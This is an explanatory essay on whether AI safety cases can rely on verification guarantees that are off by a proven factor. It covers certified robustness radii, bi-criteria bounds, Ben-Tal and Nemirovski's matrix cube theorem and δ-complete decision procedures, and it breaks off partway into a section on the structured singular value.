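# Whether safety cases for AI can accept guarantees that are off by a known factor

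## What it means for a guarantee to be off by a known factor

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and they have since spread to carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building safety (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts: an objective, an argument, evidence, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. The objective has to be an outcome, such as the system being safe enough, and not just that the system passed the best available tests.

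Some of the evidence in a safety case can be a mathematical proof that a system cannot do a certain thing under stated conditions. For many properties of AI systems, an exact proof would take more computing time than anyone has. Some faster methods come with a theorem that their answers are off by at most a known factor, such as 1.5. Whether a regulator should accept such an answer depends a good deal on which quantity the factor applies to.

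### Why exact answers are expensive

An attacker might slightly alter an image to change the label that a neural network gives it. The true radius is the largest size up to which no alteration changes the label. A standard might require a true radius of at least 0.10, on a scale where each pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1.

Checking whether a network mislabels one altered image only requires running the network on it, but proving that it mislabels no altered image is much harder. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and a network with 300 of them has up to 2<sup>300</sup> on-off patterns.

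Complexity theory makes the difficulty precise. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Does some altered image change the label?" is such a problem, because the altered image is the evidence. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. No algorithm solves all cases of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time unless P, the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, equals NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P equals NP, but nobody has proved it either way.

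Verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard, and Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the problem stays NP-hard for networks only four units wide. This is a worst-case result, and the networks people actually build may be easier to verify. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), which uses verification software to produce provable explanations of a network's output, reports that the general problem is NP-hard and that verifiers have improved rapidly in recent years.

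A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and answers "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. In a safety case, a sound method never declares an unsafe system safe, and a complete method never fails to certify a safe one.

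Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone but hard to achieve together. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. As Szász and colleagues point out, a program that searches for a harmful input and answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete, because a safe system has no harmful input to find. It is also unsound, because the search can miss a harmful input that exists. *FAME* (2026), another work on provable explanations, describes the usual compromise. The verifier computes bounds that enclose everything the network could do, so any property it passes always holds, but it answers "don't know" when the bounds are too loose to prove a true property.

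Soundness does not limit how loose a guarantee can be. The approximation factor does, because it is the largest ratio between a computed value and the true one, proved in advance for all inputs. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defines this factor for the radius. A method returns a certified radius, a size of alteration within which it has proved that the label does not change. The true radius is at least as large, and dividing it by the certified radius gives the factor by which the method undershot. If a theorem caps that ratio at the same number for every network, however large, the method has a constant factor.

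So far, the slack has been in a cautious estimate of how safe a system is. It can also be in the requirement itself, or in an estimate that understates harm. These differences follow from the definitions, and the literature has no common terms for them, but they determine what a regulator would be accepting.

### When the bound errs only on the cautious side

A certified radius is a one-sided bound that is never larger than the true radius. Suppose that a method has a proved factor of 1.5, a number made up for this example. Weng and colleagues proved that, for alterations measured by their total over all pixels, no polynomial-time method has a constant factor unless P equals NP. If the required radius is 0.10, three systems might have the following results.

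| Certified radius | Range of the true radius | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.12 to 0.18 | pass |
| 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.12 | undecided |
| 0.06 | 0.06 to 0.09 | fail |

A certified radius of 0.12 is enough for a pass without the factor, because the certificate alone proves that the true radius is at least 0.12. This would hold even if the factor were 300 or nobody had proved one. When the certified radius is 0.06, the factor proves that the true radius is at most 0.09, so the system falls short. The certified radius alone cannot prove this, since a low value may only mean that the method's lower bound was far below the true radius.

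The true radius of the system at 0.08 could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.12. A regulator who multiplied 0.08 by 1.5 would pass the system, because 0.12 is comfortably above the threshold. But if the true radius is only 0.08, some alteration of size 0.09 may well change the system's label.

If the regulator made the shortcut a rule, every system whose certified radius times 1.5 is at least 0.10 would pass. This includes any system with a certified radius of about 0.067 or more, even an unsafe one whose true radius is also 0.067. The rule would never reject a safe system, because a true radius of at least 0.10 guarantees a certified radius of at least 0.067. The rule is therefore complete, but it is unsound in the same way as the search for harmful inputs, since under both a system counts as safe if it has not been proved unsafe.

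The known factor limits which safe systems the regulator can wrongly refuse. Any system with a true radius of 0.15 or more must receive a certified radius of at least 0.10 and pass, so only safe systems with a true radius between 0.10 and 0.15 are at risk. A developer can therefore be certain of approval by building to 0.15, though this means making the system sturdier than the standard requires. Without a known factor, a method could be sound and still refuse every safe system, for example by returning a certified radius of zero for every network.

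### When the requirement itself is loosened

The only honest way to pass the system at 0.08 is to state that a radius of 0.08 is acceptable. A bi-criteria bound makes this kind of concession explicit by guaranteeing that the system meets a loosened version of the requirement and quantifying the loosening.

For example, *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) studies an agent that earns rewards while accumulating a cost, and that must with certainty keep the total cost within a budget B at every moment, such as a vehicle that has to reach another city without running out of fuel. Finding the best plan is NP-hard. With two budgets, even finding a plan that respects both is NP-hard, so accepting a slightly worse plan doesn't make the problem tractable if the plan must still respect both budgets exactly.

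McMahan and Zhu relax the budget instead. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds a plan at least as rewarding as the best plan within B, provided that no single step uses too much of the budget and the number of budgets is fixed. The plan may use up to B(1+ε), where the user chooses ε. The algorithm takes longer when ε is smaller. If ε is 1, the plan may use twice the budget.

If a car has a 50-litre tank and ε is 0.1, the plan may require 55 litres. The guarantee holds, but the car may still run out of fuel. The slack directly affects safety here, which it did not for the systems that passed on the basis of a certified radius. Whether the extra 10 per cent does any harm depends on whether 50 litres was a physical limit or already included a margin, which the theorem does not determine.

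McMahan and Zhu show, however, that the strict limit can be restored by giving the same algorithm a smaller budget, B/(1+ε), or about 45.5 litres for the car. An overrun of 10 per cent then stays within 50 litres. The performance guarantee becomes weaker, because the plan is now guaranteed only to match the best plan for 45.5 litres. That can be far worse than the best plan for 50, since a slight cut in the budget can rule out the most valuable route. On the randomly generated problems in their experiments, the two versions stayed close in value even in the worst trial.

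A regulator can make the same correction. If a method can guarantee only two-thirds of the requested radius, requesting 0.15 secures 0.10. A bi-criteria bound is therefore less alarming than it looks, as long as someone tightens the requirement before the computation. Loosening the requirement afterwards, because a system has come out at 0.08, is the same unsound shortcut as before.

### When a factor turns an underestimate into a bound

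Much safety testing instead gives a lower bound on the worst harm a system can do. Testers search for harmful cases and report the worst one they find. If they measure harm on a scale from 0 to 1 and find a case of 0.30, that result alone shows that the worst harm is at least 0.30, but it could be 0.31 or 0.95.

Now suppose that somebody has proved that this search always finds at least 2/π of the worst harm, or about 64 per cent of it. Then 0.30 is at least 2/π times the worst harm, and rearranging gives

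worst harm ≤ 0.30 × π/2 ≈ 0.471.

The underestimate is now a valid upper bound. If the regulator's limit is 0.50, the system passes. If the limit is 0.40, the result is undecided, even though everything the testers found was below 0.40. If the limit is 0.25, the system fails, and the testers can produce a case that exceeds the limit.

The figure 2/π comes from a theorem about maximising certain quadratic functions, which the monograph *Convex Optimization* (2014) states for a randomised search. The theorem guarantees that the search reaches at least 2/π of the maximum on average over its random draws. A single draw can fall below that, and multiplying its value by π/2 would then give a ceiling below the true maximum. A safety case would need a guarantee that holds for the run the testers actually made, or at least one that fails with a stated small probability.

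A similar theorem exists for attacks on AI systems. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, considered an attacker who may replace a limited number of words in a document to push a classifier towards a chosen wrong label. Finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard in general. A greedy search, which makes whichever replacement helps most at each step, reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best possible score if replacements have diminishing returns. This means that a replacement never helps more after other replacements than it did before them. Lei and colleagues proved that two simplified kinds of text classifier meet this condition.

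The paper presents the result as evidence that the greedy attack is a good one. The result also implies a guarantee for the defender, though this is an inference and not a claim in the paper. If the greedy attack gets no further than 0.30, no attack with the same allowance of replacements gets past about 0.475.

The diminishing-returns condition can easily fail. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a case where the language model BERT violates it, so the proof of that factor does not apply to BERT. The 0.30 is again only a lower bound.

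The conversion differs most from a certified radius in how much a pass depends on the factor. With the certified radius, if the proof of the factor of 1.5 had contained a mistake, the system at 0.12 would still have deserved its pass. A fail verdict might have been wrong, and the promise to developers who build to 0.15 would no longer have held, but no unsafe system would have passed. With the search, the pass depends entirely on the factor, so a regulator has reason to check much more closely that the proof is correct and that its conditions hold for the system in question.

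### Distances, and gaps found afterwards

The slack so far has been multiplicative, but it can also be additive, meaning a fixed amount rather than a factor. McMahan and Zhu prove guarantees of both kinds. If ε is 0.1 and the budget is 1,000, an additive guarantee allows spending of 1,000.1 and a multiplicative one allows 1,100. If the budget is 0.01, the additive guarantee is looser, allowing 0.11, or eleven times the budget, while the multiplicative one allows 0.011. If the budget is zero, a multiplicative guarantee allows no spending, whatever the factor. Neither kind of slack is stricter in general, and an additive figure means little without the size of the quantity it applies to.

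Bournez and colleagues use additive slack in what they call robust verification. The verifier must reject a network if some output comes within a distance δ of the forbidden region, and must accept it if every output stays more than 2δ away. If the nearest output falls in between, either answer is allowed. Even with this tolerance, the task is NP-hard for networks six units wide.

A proved factor also differs from a measured gap, which is the distance between the best lower and upper bounds found for one particular system. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier built around such gaps. The verifier looks for the smallest safety margin a network has anywhere in a region of inputs, where a negative margin means a wrong decision. The lower bound comes from a relaxation, which replaces the network with a simpler problem that can only understate the smallest margin. The upper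 bound comes from a search over real inputs, since the smallest margin cannot exceed the margin at any input tried. The verifier then splits the problem into smaller ones and tightens both bounds until they lie within a chosen distance of each other. It stops early if the lower bound rises above zero, which proves the network safe, or if the search finds a negative margin, which proves it unsafe. Li and colleagues observe that relaxations alone do not show how far they are from the truth, and that many cases stay "unknown" for that reason.

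Measuring the gap can settle whether the system with a certified radius of 0.08 passes, without a theorem about the factor by which the guarantee is off. A search may find an alteration of size 0.09 that changes the label, in which case the system fails. Or more computing time may raise the certified radius to 0.10, in which case it passes.

A measured gap is only known to hold for the systems on which it was measured. On small networks where an exact answer was available for comparison, Weng and colleagues found that the true radius was two to three times the one their fast methods certified, and the fast methods ran more than 10,000 times as quickly as the exact computation. That ratio may not hold for other networks. A proved factor does cover them, but it has to allow for the worst possible network and so may be far too pessimistic about an ordinary one. *Improving the constant in Nesterov's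 π/2-theorem* (2021) notes that a worst-case factor of π/2 leaves room for a much better approximation on a concrete problem.

### Four positions

There is no organised debate on whether safety cases should accept approximate guarantees, but one can reconstruct four positions from what control theorists, verification researchers, safety engineers and critics of formal methods have written on related questions. The first is that a regulator can accept such guarantees, because control theory has long had certificates with proved factors and engineers know how to work with them. The second is that there would often be no such guarantee to accept, because results on the hardness of approximation suggest that for many safety properties no fast method achieves a constant factor. The third, based on engineering standards, is that an approximate bound is tolerable if its error fits inside a safety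 margin fixed in advance. The fourth is that the larger danger is a guarantee, exact or approximate, resting on wrong assumptions about the world. Critics such as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) take this view in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, where they attribute the failures of modern aircraft to faulty safety requirements and never to faulty verification.

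## The case for acceptance: control theory has certificates with proved factors

Control engineers often have to guarantee how a machine will behave when they know its masses, stiffnesses and friction only to within a range. Computing an exact answer is NP-hard for several of these problems, but for some of them mathematicians have found certificates that are quick to compute and proved to be off by no more than a constant factor. Anyone who wants regulators to accept approximate guarantees can cite these certificates, because no system that lacks the certified property can pass, and the factors are small and do not grow with the size of the machine.

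The central result is the matrix cube theorem, which Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) proved in *On Tractable Approximations of Uncertain Linear Matrix Inequalities Affected by Interval Uncertainty*.

### The matrix cube problem

A symmetric matrix B is positive semidefinite if the number xᵀBx is zero or more for every vector x. Equivalently, none of its eigenvalues is negative. The eigenvalues are the factors by which the matrix stretches space along certain perpendicular directions. Many engineering requirements, including stability, can be stated as the condition that some matrix is positive semidefinite.

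Suppose that this matrix depends on L uncertain quantities. It equals B₀ when all of them have their expected values, and a deviation of size u₁ in the first quantity adds u₁B₁, and so on. If each deviation can be anything from −ρ to ρ, the possible matrices are

B₀ + u₁B₁ + … + u<sub>L</sub>B<sub>L</sub>, with every u between −ρ and ρ.

The matrix cube problem is to determine whether every matrix in a cube of level ρ is positive semidefinite. A system that meets the requirement at a larger ρ tolerates more uncertainty, so ρ plays the same role as the radius did for the image classifier.

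It is enough to check the corners of the box, where every deviation is exactly −ρ or ρ. But 50 uncertain quantities give 2<sup>50</sup> corners, more than a thousand trillion. The problem is NP-hard even when B₁ to B<sub>L</sub> all have rank 2 or less. The rank of a symmetric matrix is its number of nonzero eigenvalues.

### The certificate and its factor

For symmetric matrices, M ⪰ N means that M − N is positive semidefinite. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's certificate consists of matrices X₁ to X<sub>L</sub>, one for each uncertain quantity, that satisfy

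X<sub>i</sub> ⪰ ρB<sub>i</sub> and X<sub>i</sub> ⪰ −ρB<sub>i</sub> for every i, and B₀ ⪰ X₁ + … + X<sub>L</sub>.

Such conditions are linear matrix inequalities, which semidefinite programming can solve in polynomial time. Each X<sub>i</sub> is an allowance that covers the worst effect of the i-th quantity in either direction. If all the allowances together fit inside B₀, no combination of deviations can make the matrix fail, so the certificate is sound, with a one-line proof.

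The theorem itself concerns what happens when no certificate exists. If the inequalities have no solution at level ρ, then the larger box at level ϑρ contains a matrix that is not positive semidefinite. Write ρ̂ for the highest level that the method can certify and ρ* for the highest level at which the requirement really holds. Then

ρ̂ ≤ ρ* ≤ ϑρ̂.

The factor ϑ depends only on the largest rank among B₁ to B<sub>L</sub>, not on the size of the matrices or the number of uncertain quantities.

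| Largest rank | Factor ϑ | General bound π√k/2 for rank k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.57 |
| 2 | π/2 ≈ 1.57 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.14 |
| 8 | 2.67 | 4.44 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 15.7 |

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski gave the first four factors and the general bound. The last two factors follow from a formula in *Dilations, Linear Matrix Inequalities, the Matrix Cube Problem and Beta Distributions* (Helton, Klep and colleagues, 2014). When the rank k is divisible by 4, 1/ϑ is the probability of getting exactly k/4 heads in k/2 tosses of a fair coin. For rank 8, this is the probability of exactly two heads in four tosses, 3/8, so the factor is 8/3.

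Helton and colleagues also proved that the factor is sharp. For any smaller factor, there is a box on which the certificate is off by more, so a better analysis of the same certificate cannot improve the guarantee.

### A case small enough to work by hand

Let B₀ be the 2-by-2 identity matrix, let B₁ have 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let B₂ swap the two coordinates. The matrices in the box then have the rows (1 + u₁, u₂) and (u₂, 1 − u₁). Such a matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when u₁² + u₂² ≤ 1. At a corner of the box, u₁² and u₂² both equal ρ², so the requirement holds as long as 2ρ² ≤ 1. Therefore ρ* is 1/√2 ≈ 0.707.

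The certificate exists only up to a smaller ρ. The allowance X₁ must be at least ρB₁ and at least −ρB₁, so both of its diagonal entries are at least ρ and they add up to at least 2ρ. Turning the axes through 45 degrees shows that the diagonal entries of X₂ also add up to at least 2ρ. The sum of the two allowances can be at most B₀, whose diagonal entries add up to 2. So 4ρ is at most 2, and ρ is at most 0.5. At 0.5 the certificate exists, with both allowances equal to half the identity matrix.

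The ratio of 0.707 to 0.5 is 1.414, which is within the proved factor of 1.571. The slack arises because B₁ does the most damage along the two axes and none along the diagonals between them, while B₂ does the opposite. The certificate allows for the full damage from both in every direction, although no direction receives both in full.

This system would pass a standard that required ρ = 0.4. It would fail one that required 0.8, because 0.8 is more than 0.5 × 1.571 ≈ 0.785, and the theorem proves this failure without anyone finding a bad corner. At 0.6 the result would be undecided, although the system is safe.

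### Why the factor holds

The proof assumes the certificate fails, then constructs a corner of the larger box that violates the requirement. The 2-by-2 case shows each step.

The first step is duality. When a system of linear matrix inequalities like this one has no solution, another matrix exists that proves it has none. Here that matrix is a positive semidefinite Y. Let Y<sup>1/2</sup> be its square root, and let C<sub>i</sub> stand for Y<sup>1/2</sup>B<sub>i</sub>Y<sup>1/2</sup>. Duality then gives

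ρ × (the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of C₁ to C<sub>L</sub>) > trace of C₀,

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the example Y can be the identity matrix, so each C<sub>i</sub> is just B<sub>i</sub>. Both B₁ and B₂ have the eigenvalues 1 and −1, and the trace of B₀ is 2. The inequality becomes 4ρ > 2, which is true as soon as ρ passes 0.5, exactly where the certificate gives out.

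To move from this inequality toward a specific bad matrix, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski take a random vector ξ whose coordinates are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The average of ξᵀC₀ξ is the trace of C₀. The average absolute value of ξᵀC<sub>i</sub>ξ is at least 1/ϑ times the sum of the absolute values of C<sub>i</sub>'s eigenvalues. They define ϑ as the smallest number that makes this true for every matrix of the given rank.

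This also explains why the factor grows with the rank. A matrix of rank 1 has a single non-zero eigenvalue, so nothing can cancel, and ϑ is 1. For B₁, the quantity is ξ₁² − ξ₂², and the two terms partly cancel. Its average absolute value is 4/π ≈ 1.27, while the absolute eigenvalues add up to 2, so the loss is a factor of π/2, the largest possible at rank 2.

Raising the level from ρ to ϑρ makes up for the loss. It follows that

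ϑρ × (|ξᵀC₁ξ| + … + |ξᵀC<sub>L</sub>ξ|) − ξᵀC₀ξ

is positive on average. In the example, this average is positive at any level above π/4 ≈ 0.785, which is 0.5 times π/2.

A quantity that is positive on average must be positive for at least one draw. Take such a draw and let ζ = Y<sup>1/2</sup>ξ, so that ζᵀB<sub>i</sub>ζ equals ξᵀC<sub>i</sub>ξ. Set each deviation u<sub>i</sub> to −ϑρ if ζᵀB<sub>i</sub>ζ is positive and to ϑρ if it is negative, so that every deviation lowers the total. The matrix at that corner then gives a negative number for the vector ζ, so it is not positive semidefinite.

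In the example, the vector (0.924, 0.383) with both deviations at their lowest value gives 1 minus 1.414 times the level. This becomes negative when the level exceeds 0.707, the true limit.

The proof also suggests a way to look for actual failures, though this is an inference. When a system does not get a certificate, testers can draw random vectors, choose the signs as above and check the resulting corners. A bad corner would show that the system can actually fail. The theorem guarantees that a suitable vector exists at level ϑρ, but it does not bound the number of draws needed to find one.

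### Whether a better fast method could exist

The number π/2 had already appeared in a theorem by the mathematician Yurii Nesterov about the largest value of xᵀAx when A is positive semidefinite and every coordinate of x lies between −1 and 1. Finding this value is NP-hard. One case of the problem is splitting a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them.

*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the semidefinite relaxation overstates the true maximum by a factor of at most π/2. The relaxation replaces each product of two coordinates with an entry of a positive semidefinite matrix X that has ones on its diagonal. Its optimum can't be below the true maximum, because every allowed x produces an allowed X. To bound the gap, the paper draws a Gaussian vector whose covariance matrix is the optimal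 X and keeps only the signs of its coordinates. The average product of two such signs is 2/π times the arcsine of their correlation. When A is positive semidefinite, replacing every entry of X by its arcsine never lowers the total. The signs therefore achieve at least 2/π of the relaxation's optimum on average, and the true maximum is at least as large as that average.

This is the theorem behind the randomised search discussed earlier, where testers multiplied the worst harm they had found by π/2. They can instead report the relaxation's value directly, which is better because that value is already an upper bound on the worst harm and would remain one even if the proof of the factor contained a mistake.

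Testers who prefer to rely on the search can repeat it. Gasnikov and colleagues prove a lower bound on the chance that a single draw comes within a chosen distance of the 2/π share. For a distance of 0.05, the chance is at least 12 per cent, so the best of 108 independent draws reaches about 59 per cent of the relaxation's value, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of falling short. If that best draw had a harm of 0.30, the ceiling would be about 0.51 instead of 0.47, but it would hold for the testers' actual run unless the draws had fallen short.

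Ben-Tal and Nemirovski showed that Nesterov's theorem is a special case of their own. Suppose A is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are above zero. The entries of its inverse can then all change by at most one divided by the maximum that Nesterov's theorem bounds before the inverse may stop being positive semidefinite. Changing one entry together with its mirror image across the diagonal adds a matrix of rank at most 2, so the factor is again π/2.

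*Tight Hardness of the Non-commutative Grothendieck Problem* (Briët, Regev and Saket, 2014) proves that approximating Nesterov's maximum within any constant factor below π/2 is NP-hard. (The paper states the result for the square root of the maximum, which gives a threshold of √(2/π).) Together with the connection between Nesterov's maximum and matrix cubes, this implies that no polynomial-time method can bound ρ* for all rank-2 matrix cubes within a smaller constant factor unless P equals NP. A regulator who rejects a factor of 1.57 in the hope of a tighter general method will therefore probably never get one that runs in polynomial time.

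The constant depends on the form of the problem. If A is not positive semidefinite, the gap between Nesterov's relaxation and the true value can grow with the logarithm of the number of variables. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's factor for polynomials of degree 3 also contains a logarithm, and with 1,000 variables it is about 32 even in the most favourable case. A certificate that may be off by a factor of 32 is still sound, but failing to obtain one is very weak evidence that the system is unsafe.

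### Stability of an uncertain machine

The theorem's main application is stability analysis. A linear system changes over time according to dz/dt = A(t)z, where z lists quantities such as positions and velocities. The system is stable if z shrinks to zero from every starting point. Suppose an engineer knows each entry of A(t) only to within an interval whose width is proportional to ρ, and the entries may vary within their intervals while the system runs.

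The standard way to prove stability is to find a quadratic Lyapunov function, a quantity zᵀXz that is positive whenever z is not zero and keeps falling as the system runs, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. Since the engineer does not know which matrices will occur, the same X has to work for all of them. The Lyapunov stability radius is the largest ρ for which such an X exists.

A system with 10 state variables has 100 matrix entries. If all of them are uncertain, X has to work for 2<sup>100</sup> corner matrices, and the general problem is NP-hard. However, changing one entry of A(t) changes the condition on X by a matrix of rank at most 2, so the matrix cube theorem gives a radius that is correct to within a factor of π/2, however many state variables there are. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also found a more compact form of the computation, with 210 unknowns for this system instead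 of 5,555. They proved the same factor for the design problem, in which the engineer chooses the machine's feedback control along with X.

A later paper, *Extended Matrix Cube Theorems with Applications to μ-Theory in Control*, covers machines in which whole blocks of the matrix are uncertain. Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos (2003) found that the size of these blocks does not affect the factor, which is about 1.27 in the complex-valued case if all the uncertainty is in such blocks. They used the result to interpret a standard bound on the structured singular value μ, whose inverse is the size of the smallest structured disturbance that destabilises a system. The bound closely tracks the level of uncertainty at which a common Lyapunov function stops existing, although μ itself is much harder to approximate.

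All these factors compare the certificate with the existence of a common quadratic Lyapunov function, not with stability itself. The function's existence is a substitute property, because it implies stability but a system can be stable without such a function. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2004) point out in *On Approximate Robust Counterparts of Uncertain Semidefinite and Conic Quadratic Programs* that the two properties are equivalent only when there is no uncertainty.

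The gap between the certified limit and the true one can be larger than the proved factor. In his lecture slides *The Matrix Cube Problem*, Nemirovski considers three masses that slide with friction and are joined by springs. The certificate shows that the system stays stable when the masses and stiffnesses vary by up to 0.38 per cent. In numerical experiments the system could lose stability at 2.3 per cent, about six times as much, so the true limit lies between the two figures. If the factor of π/2 applies to these variations as it does to single matrix entries, no common quadratic Lyapunov function exists beyond 0.60 per cent.

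Suppose a standard required this machine to tolerate variations of 1 per cent. The certificate and its factor would then prove that no common quadratic Lyapunov function exists at that level, but they would not prove that the machine is unstable, so a fail is weaker evidence than before. A pass at 0.38 per cent or less is still as reliable, because the Lyapunov function implies stability. The promise to developers is also weaker. Building a machine that stays stable at 1.57 times the required level no longer guarantees approval, because the machine also needs a common Lyapunov function at that level.

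The computational part of the slack is often smaller than the theorem allows. *Degree Bounds for Polynomial Verification of the Matrix Cube Problem* reports tests on randomly generated systems with five state variables and three to eight uncertain quantities, with 100 systems for each number of uncertain quantities. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's bound could be 20 per cent below the exact Lyapunov radius, a factor of 1.25, though these gaps were measured rather than proved.

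### Why engineers may not mind the slack

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski argue for using such approximations because the level of uncertainty in real applications is normally known only "up to a factor of order of 1". Engineers therefore have much the same reasons to use the approximation as the exact condition.

Suppose a specification says a spring's stiffness may vary by 10 per cent. This figure may come from a few measurements and some judgement, and could as easily have been 8 or 15. An exact method would approve every design that tolerates 10 per cent variation. With a factor of π/2, the certificate rejects some of those designs, but only ones that fail at some variation up to 15.7 per cent. An engineer who cannot rule out variations of that size has no strong reason to want those designs approved.

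This is a good defence of the certificate's refusals, but it doesn't justify multiplying a certified level by the factor. Vague knowledge of the uncertainty is a reason for more caution, so it can't justify raising the certified level. The certificate also doesn't protect against a figure that is too low. If the stiffness really varies by 12 per cent, a design certified at 10 per cent may fail. It may also have tolerance to spare, but nobody knows how much for a particular design, so a safety case can't count on it.

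The argument also becomes weaker as the factor grows. In their 2004 overview, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski treat quadratic constraints whose uncertain data range over an intersection of ellipsoids. The factor there grows with the total rank of the matrices describing the ellipsoids, but so slowly that it stays below 6 until that total exceeds 10 million. For the engineer with the spring, a factor of 6 means that the certificate may refuse a design that tolerates nearly 60 per cent variation when the specification demands only 10, and few engineers are that unsure of their specifications.

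### Letting the user choose the slack

An engineer using the matrix cube theorem cannot choose the factor, but Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, let the user set the slack in advance. They study programs that decide whether a formula about real numbers is satisfiable, meaning that some values of its variables make it true. If formulas may contain the sine function, this problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer correctly in every case.

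A δ-complete procedure returns one of two answers. "Unsat" means the formula has no solution. "δ-sat" means it has a solution when loosened by δ, so that an equation such as f(x) = 0 becomes |f(x)| ≤ δ. If both are true, the procedure may return either. Gao and colleagues proved that such procedures exist for a wide range of functions, provided every variable is bounded.

One type of procedure repeatedly discards regions that cannot contain a solution and splits those that remain. For example, if x = y², x lies between 1 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4, the procedure can discard every y above 2 without trying individual values. If no regions are left, it returns "unsat". If a small enough region survives, it returns "δ-sat".

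The loosening makes the problem decidable, but for formulas built from polynomials, exponentials and sines, the loosened problem is still NP-complete. A δ-complete procedure always finishes with a correct answer, but it may take a very long time, whereas the matrix cube certificate can always be computed in polynomial time.

Whether the slack is safe depends on what the formula describes. Suppose a car must stop within 30 metres and δ is 0.1 metres. The engineer can write a formula for the danger: "under some allowed combination of speed, load and road surface, the car needs 30 metres or more." If the answer is "unsat", no such combination exists and the car is safe. If the answer is "δ-sat", some combination requires at least 29.9 metres. The car may still be safe, so any error is on the cautious side. Gao and colleagues argue that such an error matters little, because a system that a tiny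 change would make unsafe can hardly count as safe in practice.

If the formula describes success instead of failure, the error is on the unsafe side. Suppose the engineer asks whether some brake setting stops the car within 30 metres. An answer of "δ-sat" guarantees only that some setting stops it within 30.1 metres, so the car may hit the obstacle. This is a bi-criteria bound, like the travel plan that overran its fuel budget, and the engineer can correct for it in the same way, by asking for 29.9 metres.

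Design questions often have this second form. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) extends the approach to formulas stating that some choice works for all values of other variables, and applies it to controller design. A regulator who receives a "δ-sat" answer therefore needs to know whether satisfying the formula means that the system is dangerous or that it works. This conclusion follows from the definition, but these papers do not draw it for regulators.

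Gao and colleagues apply their method to two kinds of safety question. The first is whether a system can reach an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and "unsat" proves safety for only that many steps. The second is whether a condition the engineer proposes is an invariant, meaning that it holds at the start, every step preserves it and no unsafe state satisfies it. The engineer runs the procedure on the claim that the condition is not an invariant, and "unsat" proves that the system is safe for any number of steps. When the answer is "δ-sat", the engineer can try again with a smaller δ if time allows.

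### What this view implies for safety cases

These results concern matrices, machines and formulas, so applying them to safety cases for AI is an inference. Someone who finds the engineering argument convincing would probably want a regulator to accept a pass from a sound certificate without adjusting for its factor. The factor would matter only when a system did not pass, as with the certified radius.

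The regulator would not have to trust the developer's software either. A safety case can include the matrices X₁ to X<sub>L</sub>, and checking that they satisfy the inequalities takes only a routine eigenvalue computation, with some care about rounding errors. The δ-complete approach also allows independent checking. *Descriptive Control Theory (2014)* describes a solver called dReal that produces, along with its answer, a logical proof that a separate theorem prover can check.

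The safety case would also have to name the property that the factor refers to. "Stable, with a bound within a factor of π/2 of the true limit" would be false for the masses and springs if their true limit is near 2.3 per cent. "Has a common quadratic Lyapunov function, with a bound within a factor of π/2 of the largest level at which one exists" would be accurate, as long as someone has checked that each uncertain quantity enters with rank 2 or less. A mistake about the rank could lead to a wrong claim that a system had failed, but not to a wrong pass.

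Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's argument about rough specifications is harder to transfer to AI. An engineer can measure how much springs vary and get a roughly right figure. An attacker chooses how much to alter an image, and measuring past images doesn't show how far the next attacker will go. A required radius of 0.10 is therefore a decision about which attacks the system must withstand. A certificate can still prove that the system withstands them. But a developer whose system has a true radius of 0.12 and a certified radius of 0.08 has a stronger complaint than the maker of a borderline spring, because the system meets a standard that was chosen rather than estimated.

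## The case against: many safety properties admit no constant factor

The matrix cube theorem gives a constant factor for a substitute property, the existence of a common quadratic Lyapunov function. Engineers ultimately want to know how large a disturbance a machine can take before it becomes unstable. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can approximate that size within a guaranteed factor in general. Several properties of neural networks are also NP-hard to approximate.

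A pass from a sound certificate is valid even without a known factor. But without a factor, a refusal doesn't prove that a system falls short, and a developer can't guarantee approval by building to a stricter standard. Testers also can't use the worst harm they have found to calculate an upper limit on harm.

### The structured singular value and its upper bound

Control engineers often describe an uncertain machine as a feedback loop between two matrices, M for the known part and Δ for the unknown part. The machine reaches the edge of stability when some nonzero signal passes through both and returns unchanged. This happens when the determinant of I − MΔ is zero, where I is the identity matrix.

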